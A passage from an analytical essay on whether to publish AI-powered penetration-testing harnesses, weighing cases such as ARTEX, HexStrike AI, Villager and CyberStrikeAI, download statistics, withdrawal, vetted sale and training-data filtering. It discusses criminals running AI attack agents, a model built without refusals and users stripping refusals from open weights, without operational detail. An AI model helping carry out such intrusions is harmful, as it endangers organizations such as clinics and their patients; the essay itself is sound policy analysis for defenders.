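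WhiteRabbitNeo was meant for a different group of defenders, companies that want to test their own systems. The model is free to download and trained to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, without the refusals built into most models. Andy Manoske, a vice president at its main sponsor, Kindo, told SecurityWeek that the major models would not help companies with this testing. He acknowledged that WhiteRabbitNeo was dual-use and compared it to an open-source AI version of Metasploit. Anthropic and OpenAI have since created programs for verified testers, so his argument is now weaker when applied to large firms. It still applies to the clinic's tester, who works alone and can't get the access meant for penetration tests.

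Manoske also said that WhiteRabbitNeo is meant to write exploits that are hard to disguise, so that security software can recognize them, because "Genuine pentesters don't need obfuscation." But some testers do need it, because a client may pay them to find out whether its staff would notice a stealthy intruder. Criminals can also have another model rewrite the code, so this precaution probably stops only those who make little effort.

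The AI Cyber Challenge is a better example of a release that favors defenders. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this contest for systems that find flaws in source code and write patches for them. In the August 2025 final, the seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, and the teams agreed to make the systems open source. A criminal can use the part that finds flaws but has no use for the patches. Maintainers of projects such as curl need the patches most, because reports now reach them faster than they can fix the problems. The tester's harness lacks this advantage because it only breaks in.

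Another argument for release is that defenders learn to detect the tools they can study. Litvak's work provides some evidence for this. Intezer searched for code from a public library that the North Korea-linked Lazarus group had built into its malware, and found many samples that security software had almost entirely missed. *Misconceptions* gives the example of Mimikatz, a tool that extracts Windows passwords and that many security products can now counter.

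*Adding to the Dialogue* doubts that even a quarter of organizations could respond quickly to a new tool, since most can barely manage basic security. It acknowledges that this is an impression and suggests a survey. But a clinic doesn't have to study the tool itself, because its antivirus vendor can do so once for all its customers. The repackaging that Hilt and Zahravi describe is a bigger problem, because published code that gives defenders a pattern to look for also shows attackers what to change.

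Researchers need an attack agent's code to check claims about it. For example, the code of the research harness cochise is public, so other researchers can run it with newer models and see how much of its success comes from the model. But reproducibility only requires that other researchers can get the code. It is therefore a stronger argument for sharing code with researchers, including independent ones, than for putting it online for anyone.

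Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* argues more broadly for outside checking. A successful hack disproves a company's claim that its product is secure. The booking company would have gone on believing that its site protected patients' letters if nobody had tested it. This is a good reason for outsiders to have capable tools, but the spread of those tools puts others at risk as well as the companies that sell insecure software.

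### Would attackers have the tools anyway?

Many supporters of release say that attackers will build or buy an equivalent. Hexacorn's *Le coût du développement des capacités* treats the cost of building one as negligible. This estimate assumes that the attackers already have people and procedures and need to replace only one tool, which fits an established gang better than a beginner.

*Adding to the Dialogue* agrees that criminals would write their own tools, but argues that their budgets are limited, so whatever they spend on a tool they can't spend on something else. This is true, but by late 2026 the cost has probably become small for anyone with a good coding model, and it is smaller still for someone who downloads ARTEX, Cairn or CyberStrikeAI. The argument that attackers already have equivalent tools was weak when researchers released the first agents in 2023, but it is much stronger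 for someone publishing the twentieth framework.

By the same argument, criminals and honest testers both lose little if the tester withholds her harness, because both can already download free ones. To claim that releasing it has a large benefit, she has to explain what it does for defenders that the free ones don't.

Supporters also point out that closed tools leak, so secrecy gives power to a few people without keeping the tools from criminals. The maker of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating attacks, checks its buyers, but *Misconceptions* claims, without giving a count, that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet run pirated copies. Even the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost control of its tools, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published.

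*Misconceptions* concludes that the NSA leak made the world more secure, because companies fixed the flaws and defenders could study the techniques. This conclusion is too generous, because in May 2017 the WannaCry worm used one of the leaked exploits to lock computers around the world, including those of hundreds of British family doctors' practices. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. It protected organizations that installed it quickly, but many practices like the clinic remained vulnerable. The leak shows that secrecy can fail, but it is weak evidence for releasing attack tools on purpose.

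### The case against release

Attackers can act sooner than defenders because they can download a released testing tool and use it without getting anyone's consent or waiting for a fix. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue more generally that exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. They also warn that groups with poor access to AI can't use it to protect themselves, so their analysis gives reasons against both release and restriction.

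Happe and colleagues conclude that agents will favor attackers in the short term, even if defenders gain access to better testing later. They cite an experiment that used bug reports to trick automatic repair programs into adding flaws. Attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defenses caught only about 62% of the attempts. The experiment illustrates how uneven the costs can be, but this kind of attack is specialized, so the ratio shouldn't be applied to a penetration-testing harness.

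A second worry is that frameworks remove the need for skill, which once kept most people from hacking. There is good evidence that AI lowers this barrier, but less evidence that frameworks do. The novice in Addis Ababa broke into 14 organizations with ordinary programming agents, so he didn't need a published attack framework. A framework may still save a beginner from working out what to ask for. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of beginners the same model and only one group the framework.

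Harnesses also become stronger with each new model, as cochise did. Happe and colleagues note that researchers often justify publishing a prototype by saying that it is too weak for real attacks. This is a bad excuse, because a later model can make the same prototype stronger. But new models strengthen rival harnesses too, so a future attacker may be far more capable without the published harness having contributed much.

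The newest objection is that published techniques become training data. Patrick Fussell, who leads simulated attacks for clients at IBM, explains the process in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. After a researcher publishes a technique, a company collects the page along with much of the internet and trains a model on it. Before such models existed, a beginner who read the page still had to set up a laboratory and work through failures, which gave defenders time to prepare. The model can now do much of that work.

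Fussell supported sharing in the past but expects serious research to move into invitation-only groups. He sees early signs of this in conference talks that omit the code. He acknowledges that newcomers would find it harder to learn the trade, but he welcomes the prospect that techniques would stay effective for longer and professionals would regain their lead over everyone else. IBM would also benefit, because it sells professional testing.

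His article contains no measurements, and his argument is weaker than it first appears. One more write-up adds little to what a model has already learned. Agents can also search the web, so an attacker can use a new post on the day it appears, even if no model is trained on it. WhiteRabbitNeo, for example, looks up new entries in public vulnerability databases. And Claude Mythos Preview became very good at hacking without any training aimed at cybersecurity. His argument is strongest for rare techniques that a model couldn't work out on its own. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a small model, leaving write-ups of certain techniques out of one copy's training data, and comparing how well the two carry out those techniques.

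### What downloads and boasts are worth

Two releases from the summer of 2025 became standard warnings about open AI attack tools. The first is Villager, which connects DeepSeek's models to hacking programs and accepts instructions in ordinary language. A Chinese group called Cyberspike put it on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, on July 23. Regalado and Rousseau (2025), in *Cyberspike Villager*, counted 10,030 downloads by September 11, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads* soon reported nearly 11,000.

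A package's download count doesn't show how many people use it. Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that PyPI doesn't display download counts, partly because they are "highly inaccurate". Some downloads come from mirrors, which automatically copy the whole package index. According to PyPI Stats, mirrors may inflate the counts of less common packages in particular. In a mailing-list exchange, holger (2013) quotes Donald Stufft's estimate that a new package gets two or three thousand downloads from what look like mirrors. Holger suspected a counting error instead, but either explanation makes the total less meaningful.

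The download figures for Villager are also hard to reconcile. Regalado and Rousseau observed a little over 200 downloads every three days. At that rate, it would have had only about 3,300 downloads in the 50 days since its release, a third of the total. The rest must have come in bursts, perhaps from mirrors and security scanners fetching each new version, or from people who had read about it. Nobody can tell from a download count which downloaders were criminals or whether they ran the program.

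Regalado and Rousseau also describe Villager as "in active use on VirusTotal", a website where people upload suspicious files to have them checked. An upload shows only that somebody had a copy, and their report names no victim of an attack. Villager's design gives better grounds for suspicion, because it runs its tools in temporary compartments that erase their logs after 24 hours, and an honest tester needs those logs. Cyberspike's earlier product also included a well-known program for secretly controlling other people's computers.

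The second release is HexStrike AI, a free framework by Muhammad Osama that lets models such as Claude and GPT operate more than 150 security tools. Check Point's *Hexstrike-AI* reported that within hours of the release, criminals were discussing how to use it to exploit three flaws in NetScaler, Citrix equipment that many organizations use for remote access. Some people on underground forums claimed to have exploited the flaws with HexStrike AI, and some offered to sell lists of apparently vulnerable machines.

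People who sell access to computers have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Check Point's timing is also unclear, because elsewhere it dates the discussions to the 12 hours after Citrix disclosed the flaws on August 26, rather than after the tool's release. Attackers were already exploiting one of the three flaws when Citrix disclosed it, so they evidently didn't need HexStrike AI to do so. The evidence for the widely repeated figure of ten minutes is about as weak. Check Point attributes the figure to the criminals in one place, and in another says only that a task can be "initiated" in that time.

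Osama said in iTNews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* that defenders could use the same technology to detect attacks and install fixes faster. Defenders did work fast in this case. *Hackers use new HexStrike-AI tool to rapidly exploit n-day flaws* (Toulas, 2025) cites a Shadowserver Foundation count in which the number of systems open to the worst flaw fell from 28,000 to nearly 8,000 in a week. The drop doesn't show that HexStrike AI helped any of the defenders, and attackers still had thousands of targets.

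Weak evidence can look stronger as people repeat it. OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the tool's use resulted in "real-world security breaches". The entry lists nine news articles, but several of them relay Check Point's report, so they don't confirm it independently. The Register's headline said only that criminals "boast" of using the tool. The database classed HexStrike AI as an incident based largely on forum posts, but it classed T3MP3ST, a similar open-source tool, as a hazard because nobody had reported harm (OECD's *AI Tool T3MP3ST Automates Hacking with Claude Code*).

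The warnings of 2025 were poorly supported, but they were right about the danger. By the end of 2026, investigators had confirmed victims of ARTEX and Cairn. Hadrian's *Open source AI is accelerating the weaponization cycle* had earlier reported that researchers saw CyberStrikeAI running at 21 internet addresses over five weeks in January and February, with some early use against firewalls. A running server is better evidence than a download, and a confirmed victim is better still. None of this shows how many of the break-ins would have happened without these tools. Investigators could learn more by checking whether the same attackers had broken into as many organizations with other software before the tools were released.

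### Counting attacks added and attacks prevented

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what attackers could already do without it. Defenders' gains need the same treatment, because some of them would have protected themselves anyway. The balance is then simple:

Net effect = attacks added − attacks prevented

Releasing an attack tool does more harm than good if it causes more break-ins than it prevents. A break-in counts as caused by the release only if it would not have happened otherwise.

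Suppose the tester publishes her harness. All the numbers below are invented, and they cover the first year.

| Step | Invented number |
|---|---|
| Break-ins that criminals carry out with the harness | 1,000 |
| Share they would have carried out anyway with other tools | 95% |
| **Attacks added** | **50** |
| Organizations that test themselves with the harness | 2,000 |
| Share that would have run an equally good test anyway | 50% |
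| Chance that an untested organization suffers a break-in | 10% |
| Share of those break-ins that testing and fixing prevent | 40% |
| **Attacks prevented** | **40** |

Of the 1,000 break-ins that use the harness, 5% would not otherwise have happened, so the release adds 50. It also leads 1,000 organizations to run a test they would not have run. Without the test they would suffer 100 break-ins, and testing prevents 40 of those. The release therefore causes a net ten extra break-ins. An opponent who counted all 1,000 break-ins would exaggerate the harm twentyfold. Half of the 2,000 tests would have happened anyway, so a supporter who counted them all would double the benefit.

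The release breaks even if criminals would have carried out 96% of the break-ins anyway, because it then adds 40 attacks and prevents 40. At 99%, it adds ten attacks, 30 fewer than it prevents. At 80%, it adds 200, which is 160 more than it prevents. The other assumptions matter less within a plausible range. If twice as many organizations tested themselves, the harness would prevent 80 attacks and the break-even point would fall to 92%. If half as many did, the break-even point would rise to 98%.

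The result therefore depends mostly on how easily criminals could replace the harness. Nobody can measure that share to within a few percentage points, but the tester can get a rough idea by running existing free frameworks with the same model on her isolated copy of the booking site. If they open the other patient's letter about as often as her harness does, criminals gain little from hers. She would also have to lower her estimate of the benefit, because more of the defenders could have run an equally good test with one of the free frameworks.

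Timing also changes the balance. If organizations need three months to test their systems and install fixes, the harness adds about 12 attacks in that period and prevents none. Over the whole year, it then prevents 30 attacks instead of 40. The delay makes the first months after a release the most dangerous, which is consistent with Happe and colleagues' view that attackers gain first.

The fact that a harness improves with each model does not settle whether releasing it does more harm than good. Suppose a stronger model doubles the number of break-ins with the harness to 2,000 and improves testing enough to prevent 60 attacks. If the share of break-ins that would have happened anyway stays at 95%, the release adds 100 attacks, more than it prevents. But if the same model improves rival tools so much that the share rises to 98%, the release adds only 40 attacks and does more good than harm.

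The calculation counts every break-in equally, although one may expose a mailing list and another may close a hospital. Weighting each attack by the damage it does would fix this but add another uncertain number. The calculation also assumes that an attacker who fails at one clinic doesn't succeed at another instead. That is doubtful if he has time for only a few targets, but more reasonable if his agents already try every clinic on a list at $4 an attempt, because he would have attacked the next clinic anyway.

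### Disagreements about facts and about values

Research could settle some of the dispute, at least roughly. The two sides disagree about how many attackers would find or build another tool if one were withheld, and how much a framework helps a beginner who already has a good model. They also disagree about how many small organizations would test themselves if the software were free, and how quickly detection improves after a release. Better data could change the minds of people who judge a release by whether it prevents more attacks than it enables.

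Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. *Misconceptions* notes approvingly that Thompson considers criminals the ones truly to blame for their crimes, but the two differ on whether a toolmaker should still hold back because of what criminals will do. At the break-even point, someone who counts every attack equally would be indifferent to releasing the harness, while someone who thinks helping a thief is worse than failing to help a clinic would refuse to release it, perhaps even well beyond that point.

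Happe and colleagues describe a similar conflict between the medical rule to do no harm and the hacker tradition of full disclosure. Under the medical rule, a researcher should withhold a tool that lowers the barrier to misuse much more than it helps defense. *Misconceptions* treats free access to such knowledge as part of an open society, and on that view restricting it would require much stronger evidence of harm. Because the evidence here is thin, people's conclusions depend heavily on which side they think has to prove its case.

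They also disagree about who should decide. *Adding to the Dialogue* accepts that restricting tools would create gatekeepers but argues that this could be good, as it is in medicine, where some drugs need a prescription. Its opponents distrust the people who would control access. A case study from Santa Clara University describes a dispute at the software company Salesforce. The company's security team had built Meatpistol, which cut the time needed to create new malicious code from days to seconds, and planned to publish the code so that other researchers could improve it. An executive told them not to. He may have been right about the danger, but a company also has its reputation to protect, and outsiders had no say in the decision.

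Finally, a release harms different people from those it protects. In the invented example, 40 organizations avoid a break-in because someone there had time to run a test, while 50 others suffer one. Many of the 50 would be places like the clinic, which had nobody to run the harness and may never have heard of it. A release that prevented slightly more attacks than it added could still be unfair to them, and counting attacks cannot determine how much that unfairness should matter.

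## Choosing how to release a tool, and whether it can be withdrawn

The clinic's tester has options between putting her whole harness online and telling nobody about it. She can publish part of it, limit who gets a copy, delay its release, or run it for other people. Each of these choices keeps the harness from some attackers but also from some honest users, and most of them are hard to reverse.

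### Between full release and silence

The most cautious way to publish is to describe the results and withhold the code. Clinics and software makers would learn what such an agent can do, and a thief who can't program would have nothing to run. But honest testers couldn't run it either, and other researchers couldn't check her claims. Withholding the code also fails if somebody can rebuild it from the description. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap between it and the other models. A harness can evidently add a lot to an ordinary model, which is a reason to keep a good one private. But if good ones are cheap to build, withholding hers may delay a capable attacker by only a few weeks.

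She could also publish the code without its most dangerous parts, such as the prompts that direct the attack. This would stop people who can only run what they download. Honest testers would have to write the missing parts themselves, and some criminals would use a coding model to do the same. An omission protects people only if the missing part is hard to rebuild, however alarming that part looks. Deleting the script that requests letters by number would therefore achieve almost nothing.

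Giving the code only to vetted users keeps it from strangers and lets the researcher warn every user if something goes wrong. Vetting takes up her time and excludes honest people who can't easily prove who they are. It fails if one recipient leaks a copy or gets hacked. If each recipient has a 1% chance per year of losing control of the code, the annual chance of at least one leak is 11% with 12 recipients and 99% with 500. Vetting therefore suits a short list of users much better than a whole profession.

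Waiting to release a tool until defenders are ready makes sense if a specific event will make them ready, such as a fix or an update to the main antivirus products, but honest users go without the tool in the meantime. A general harness has no single fix to wait for, so the delay may continue indefinitely, and newer models keep making the harness stronger.

With any of these options, she can also publish detection rules, the patterns that security software looks for. The rules help only defenders who have such software, and they make an honest tester easier to catch when a client wants a stealthy test. They also go out of date. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that ARTEX agents replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes, which soon made lists of addresses useless. Patterns of behavior, such as sign-in attempts exactly one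 second apart, stayed useful longer because they carried over from one version of ARTEX to the next.

Selling the tool under license creates a contract and a record of who paid, and the income can fund support. But the price excludes testers with small budgets, and criminals can remove the license check from a stolen copy.

In a hosted service, she would run the harness herself and give customers only the reports, much as structured access works for models. She could enforce the scope of every test and shut the service down. But customers would have to trust her with a list of their weaknesses, and a break-in at her firm would expose every customer's list at once. She would also need proof that each customer may authorize a test. Some services ask customers to put a particular file on their website to show that they control it. But a thief who had already broken into the site could do this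 too, and the clinic might not be able to, because another company runs its booking site.

### ARTEX after its removal

Autumn-27, the developer of ARTEX, released the tool in full and later tried to withdraw it. The Wall Street Journal identified him as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that he published the code on GitHub on July 26, 2026. On October 8, after reports of attacks, he removed it and posted a statement denying any connection with the attacks, which he said went against his intentions. He also announced that ARTEX would become closed source and receive no more updates.

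He could not recall the copies. GitHub lets any user make a fork, which is a complete copy of a public project, and forks survive when the original disappears. His license, the AGPL, also gives irrevocable permission to anyone who follows its terms. He could close his own future versions, but he couldn't order people to stop sharing the version they already had.

Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November. In a newsletter the same day, he said he had asked them about requests to take it down. The newsletter's title, *I’m not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026), suggests that at least one of them refused.

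The argument that the code is already everywhere is fairly good for someone who keeps an exact copy, since deleting one of thousands changes little. It is much weaker for people who improve the tool. One fork is advertised as continuously maintained, so updates continued after the author stopped making them. Someone else published an English translation on the day of the removal, which made ARTEX accessible to people who can't read Chinese. By November 24 the translation had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. The original had collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars in ten weeks.

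The security company Intezer found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June 1 and November 24. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the code was removed. The Hacker News concludes that the removal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that the opposite happened.

ARTEX kept spreading after the original was removed, but the figures don't show that the removal helped it spread. Fewer than ten new panels a week appeared in August, and the total before October 8 was 831. Nearly 800 of those therefore appeared in September and the first week of October, or about 150 a week, so rapid growth had already begun. The number of new panels then rose to between 900 and 1,300 a week. The removal may have drawn attention to the tool, but so did the attacks, the news coverage and the FBI's warning. Nobody knows how many panels there would have been if the original had stayed online.

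The total also exaggerates the number of users. Intezer counted internet addresses, and half of the panels were reachable for eight days or less. Someone who moved to a new server every eight days would be counted about six times between the removal and November 24. The roughly 4,200 panels online in the final week are a better measure of current use, although many belonged to researchers and hired testers. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reported 1,465 exposed machines in early November, but that count came from another company's scans, so comparing the two doesn't give a growth rate.

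At least one copy of ARTEX contained a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it, according to YAC News. The copy was a ready-to-run package on Docker Hub, a public library of software, and people downloaded it about 9,000 times. Sixty-two installations visible on the internet were running it between November 2 and 4. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

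The gap between 9,000 downloads and 62 visible installations is another reason to distrust download counts, though firewalls may have hidden other installations. The backdoor put honest testers at risk as well as criminals. If the clinic's tester had installed this package, a stranger could have taken the clinic's passwords from her machine. Removing the official version makes this danger worse, because users no longer have a trusted original to compare with the copies.

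### CyberStrikeAI under a new owner

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, made the second withdrawal of the autumn soon after acquiring the tool, CyberStrikeAI, toward the end of September 2026. *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push* (Veloso, 2026) reported on October 2 that the company would keep the open-source version available and add a paid edition for businesses. By ThreatBook's count, the tool was already running in more than 2,300 networks.

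Less than eight weeks later, on November 26, ThreatBook discontinued the open version and removed it from GitHub. It said it did so because attackers worldwide were increasingly using AI testing tools, including this one. A closed edition with more features would be available to "verified enterprises only".

ThreatBook also gained commercially, because its paid edition no longer competes with an official free one. Its explanation could still be true, since the security company Kaspersky had earlier that month described attackers using CyberStrikeAI against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. But the tool had already been abused, and a buyer could have foreseen more abuse before promising to keep it open. Honest users who relied on the promise now have to find another tool, buy the paid edition or trust a fork.

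The open-source version of CyberStrikeAI had over 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars before its removal, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), and independent forks remained available afterward. ThreatBook warned users to question whether forks were safe, which is good advice after the ARTEX backdoor, even though it also directs customers toward ThreatBook's own product. The withdrawal happened less than two weeks ago, so it is too early to tell whether it has reduced attacks.

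### What withdrawing a tool achieves

When a tool is withdrawn, its original author stops adding features, fixing faults and answering questions, some of which may come from criminals. If nobody competent takes over, the tool gradually stops working as the models and programs it depends on change. Withdrawing ARTEX achieved less than it could have because others continued the work.

Withdrawal should also put off some casual users, who follow an old link, find nothing and give up. The ARTEX counts show no sign of this, but they can't rule it out, because they include only people who managed to run the tool. A beginner who searches for the name will find a fork quickly, so the effect is probably strongest for obscure tools that few people have copied.

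An author also has personal reasons to withdraw a tool. He may not want to keep supplying something he knows thieves are using, even if they can get it elsewhere. Reports of real attacks also give him a legal reason in Britain, where supplying a tool can be an offense if the supplier believes criminal use is likely.

Withdrawing a tool doesn't disable existing copies or stop users from switching to another framework. The FBI warned in November that people could still get one withdrawn tool through forks, archived copies and a paid version called ARTEX PRO. That month, Switzerland's cybersecurity center said the number of AI agents reachable on the internet had almost doubled since October.

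Ending updates can also hurt honest users more than criminals. In late November, nearly two months after the author stopped working on ARTEX, researchers published flaws that let a target take over the tool, The Hacker News reported. Those flaws will remain in every copy unless the people maintaining the forks fix them. A tester who holds clients' passwords shouldn't accept that risk, though a thief may.

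An author who withdraws a tool can still help the people it endangers by publishing detection rules based on his knowledge of how it behaves. He can also publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the last genuine version, which lets people recognize a tampered copy. The checksum would also help criminals avoid booby-trapped copies, so the detection rules are more clearly useful.

### Cobalt Strike and vetted sale

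The attack simulator Cobalt Strike shows how much control a maker keeps by selling a tool to vetted buyers instead of giving it away. It has been on sale since 2012, and its current owner, Fortra, charges several thousand dollars per user per year.

Criminals still obtained copies, removed the license protection and shared them. Microsoft said in April 2023 that ransomware groups using cracked copies had been linked to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. A single leak can make a vetted sale fail in much the same way as an open release, because the cracked program runs without the seller's involvement.

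The cracked copies were illegal, which gave Fortra one advantage over ARTEX's author. In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organizations use to share threat information, obtained a US court order against servers that criminals used to run the copies. Their case rested partly on copyright. The author of an open-source tool can't use copyright against people who follow the license, because the license already lets everyone copy the tool.

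In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation against unlicensed copies. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that investigators had notified internet companies in 27 countries about 690 addresses, 593 of which (86%) the companies had taken down by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorized copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80% over two years.

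The reported 80% fall in Cobalt Strike copies is the best evidence that anyone can partly undo the spread of an attack tool. However, the figure comes from a company with an interest in the result, and investigators may have missed some copies. Criminals also moved to other programs, including Sliver, a free alternative. The fall in copies therefore doesn't mean that attacks fell by 80%, or at all.

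The effort also took two large companies, courts and police forces in several countries. The clinic's tester could adopt Fortra's license and buyer checks, but she couldn't spend two years hunting for stolen copies of a harness.

### Removing attack material from a model's training

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released, and users can remove its refusals. A developer who wants a lasting safeguard may therefore try to keep the model from learning dangerous skills.

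Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and whose weights it published on November 4. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

Without the filtering, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor. The filtering removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. This suggests that the model's hacking ability comes largely from general skill at programming and solving problems, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the product. Claude Mythos Preview supports the same conclusion, since it became good at hacking without specific training in it.

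A drop of 9.5 points matters more in a long attack than in a single task. If an intrusion takes five steps, and the model's chance of completing each one equals its test score, the unfiltered model would complete all five about 61% of the time and the filtered one about 35%. But an attacker can try again, and the filtered model would succeed about 58% of the time with two independent attempts and about 72% with three. If attempts cost only a few dollars each, the filtering makes attacks slightly more expensive without preventing them.

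Filtering probably works better where danger depends on specialized knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material. But they could still use such information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A hacking agent can search the web and read manuals as it works, so its harness can supply much of what the filter removed.

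The 9.5-point drop affects honest testers as much as thieves. That may be acceptable, since the model is still far better than the one it replaced, and other makers could try the same thing cheaply. But one test of one model doesn't show which skills disappeared. Filtering that mainly removed knowledge of old, well-known attacks would hinder beginners most, while removing rare techniques might do more to slow skilled attackers. Moonshot or an outside laboratory could find out by comparing the two versions on tasks of each type, and could also measure how much further training it takes to restore the lost skill.

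### A decision about the tester's harness

The clinic's tester first compares her harness with the free frameworks, using the same model on her isolated copy of the booking site. Suppose the best free framework opens another patient's letter in 5 of 20 runs, while her harness does so in 14 of 20. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so releasing her harness would give thieves something they can't already download, at least for this kind of flaw.

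The break-even calculation rules out full release for now, because criminals couldn't easily replace the harness and defenders would benefit only slowly.

Releasing nothing would waste the parts of her work that mainly help defenders, so she publishes the log patterns from her paper as detection rules. She also releases the code for the target list, the logs and the automatic stop as a separate open-source project, since a thief has no reason to want it and honest testers can add it to whatever framework they use.

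The attack code could do the most good at the companies that make booking software, because each can fix a flaw for hundreds of clinics at once. Suppose there are 12 such companies. She could send them all the code, but she would then depend on each one to protect it. She decides instead to offer a small hosted service, in which each company sends her a copy of its software filled with invented patient records, and she tests it and returns a report. At two days per company, this is 24 days of work, which she can charge for. The companies own the software, so they can authorize the tests, and she never touches a live site.

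Two researchers want to check her paper's results. She lets them run the harness on her machine over a secured connection, so they can verify the success rates without taking a copy. They can't examine it as freely as they could on their own machines, but a leak is much less likely.

She doesn't sell licenses, because she couldn't pursue people who cracked them. A fixed delay before full release wouldn't help much either, since no single fix would make clinics safe from the harness. She sets a date six months ahead to repeat the comparison with the free frameworks. She can still release the harness then, but if she released it now she couldn't withdraw it. Waiting also has a downside, because a small testing firm might have used the harness to protect its clients in the meantime.

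Several discoveries would change her decision.

| What she might learn | What she should do then |
|---|---|
| Free frameworks now open the letter as often as her harness, but stray outside their scope much more | Release the whole harness, because thieves gain little and honest testers get a safer tool |
| Free frameworks match her harness in both respects | Release it only if researchers need the code, since it offers defenders little else |
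| A new model avoids her log patterns in most runs | Limit the hosted tests to isolated copies with no outside access, and publish new patterns before considering any release |
| The booking companies refuse her service but would run the harness themselves | Give copies to the few that can protect it and will fix what they find |
| Someone steals the harness and posts it publicly | Warn clinics, publish rules for detecting that copy, and give defenders the code if it spreads widely |

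The first discovery is the most likely, because free frameworks improve with each new model and their developers can read her paper. If it happens, she will have kept the harness private for only a few months, but the booking companies will have had that time to fix their software.
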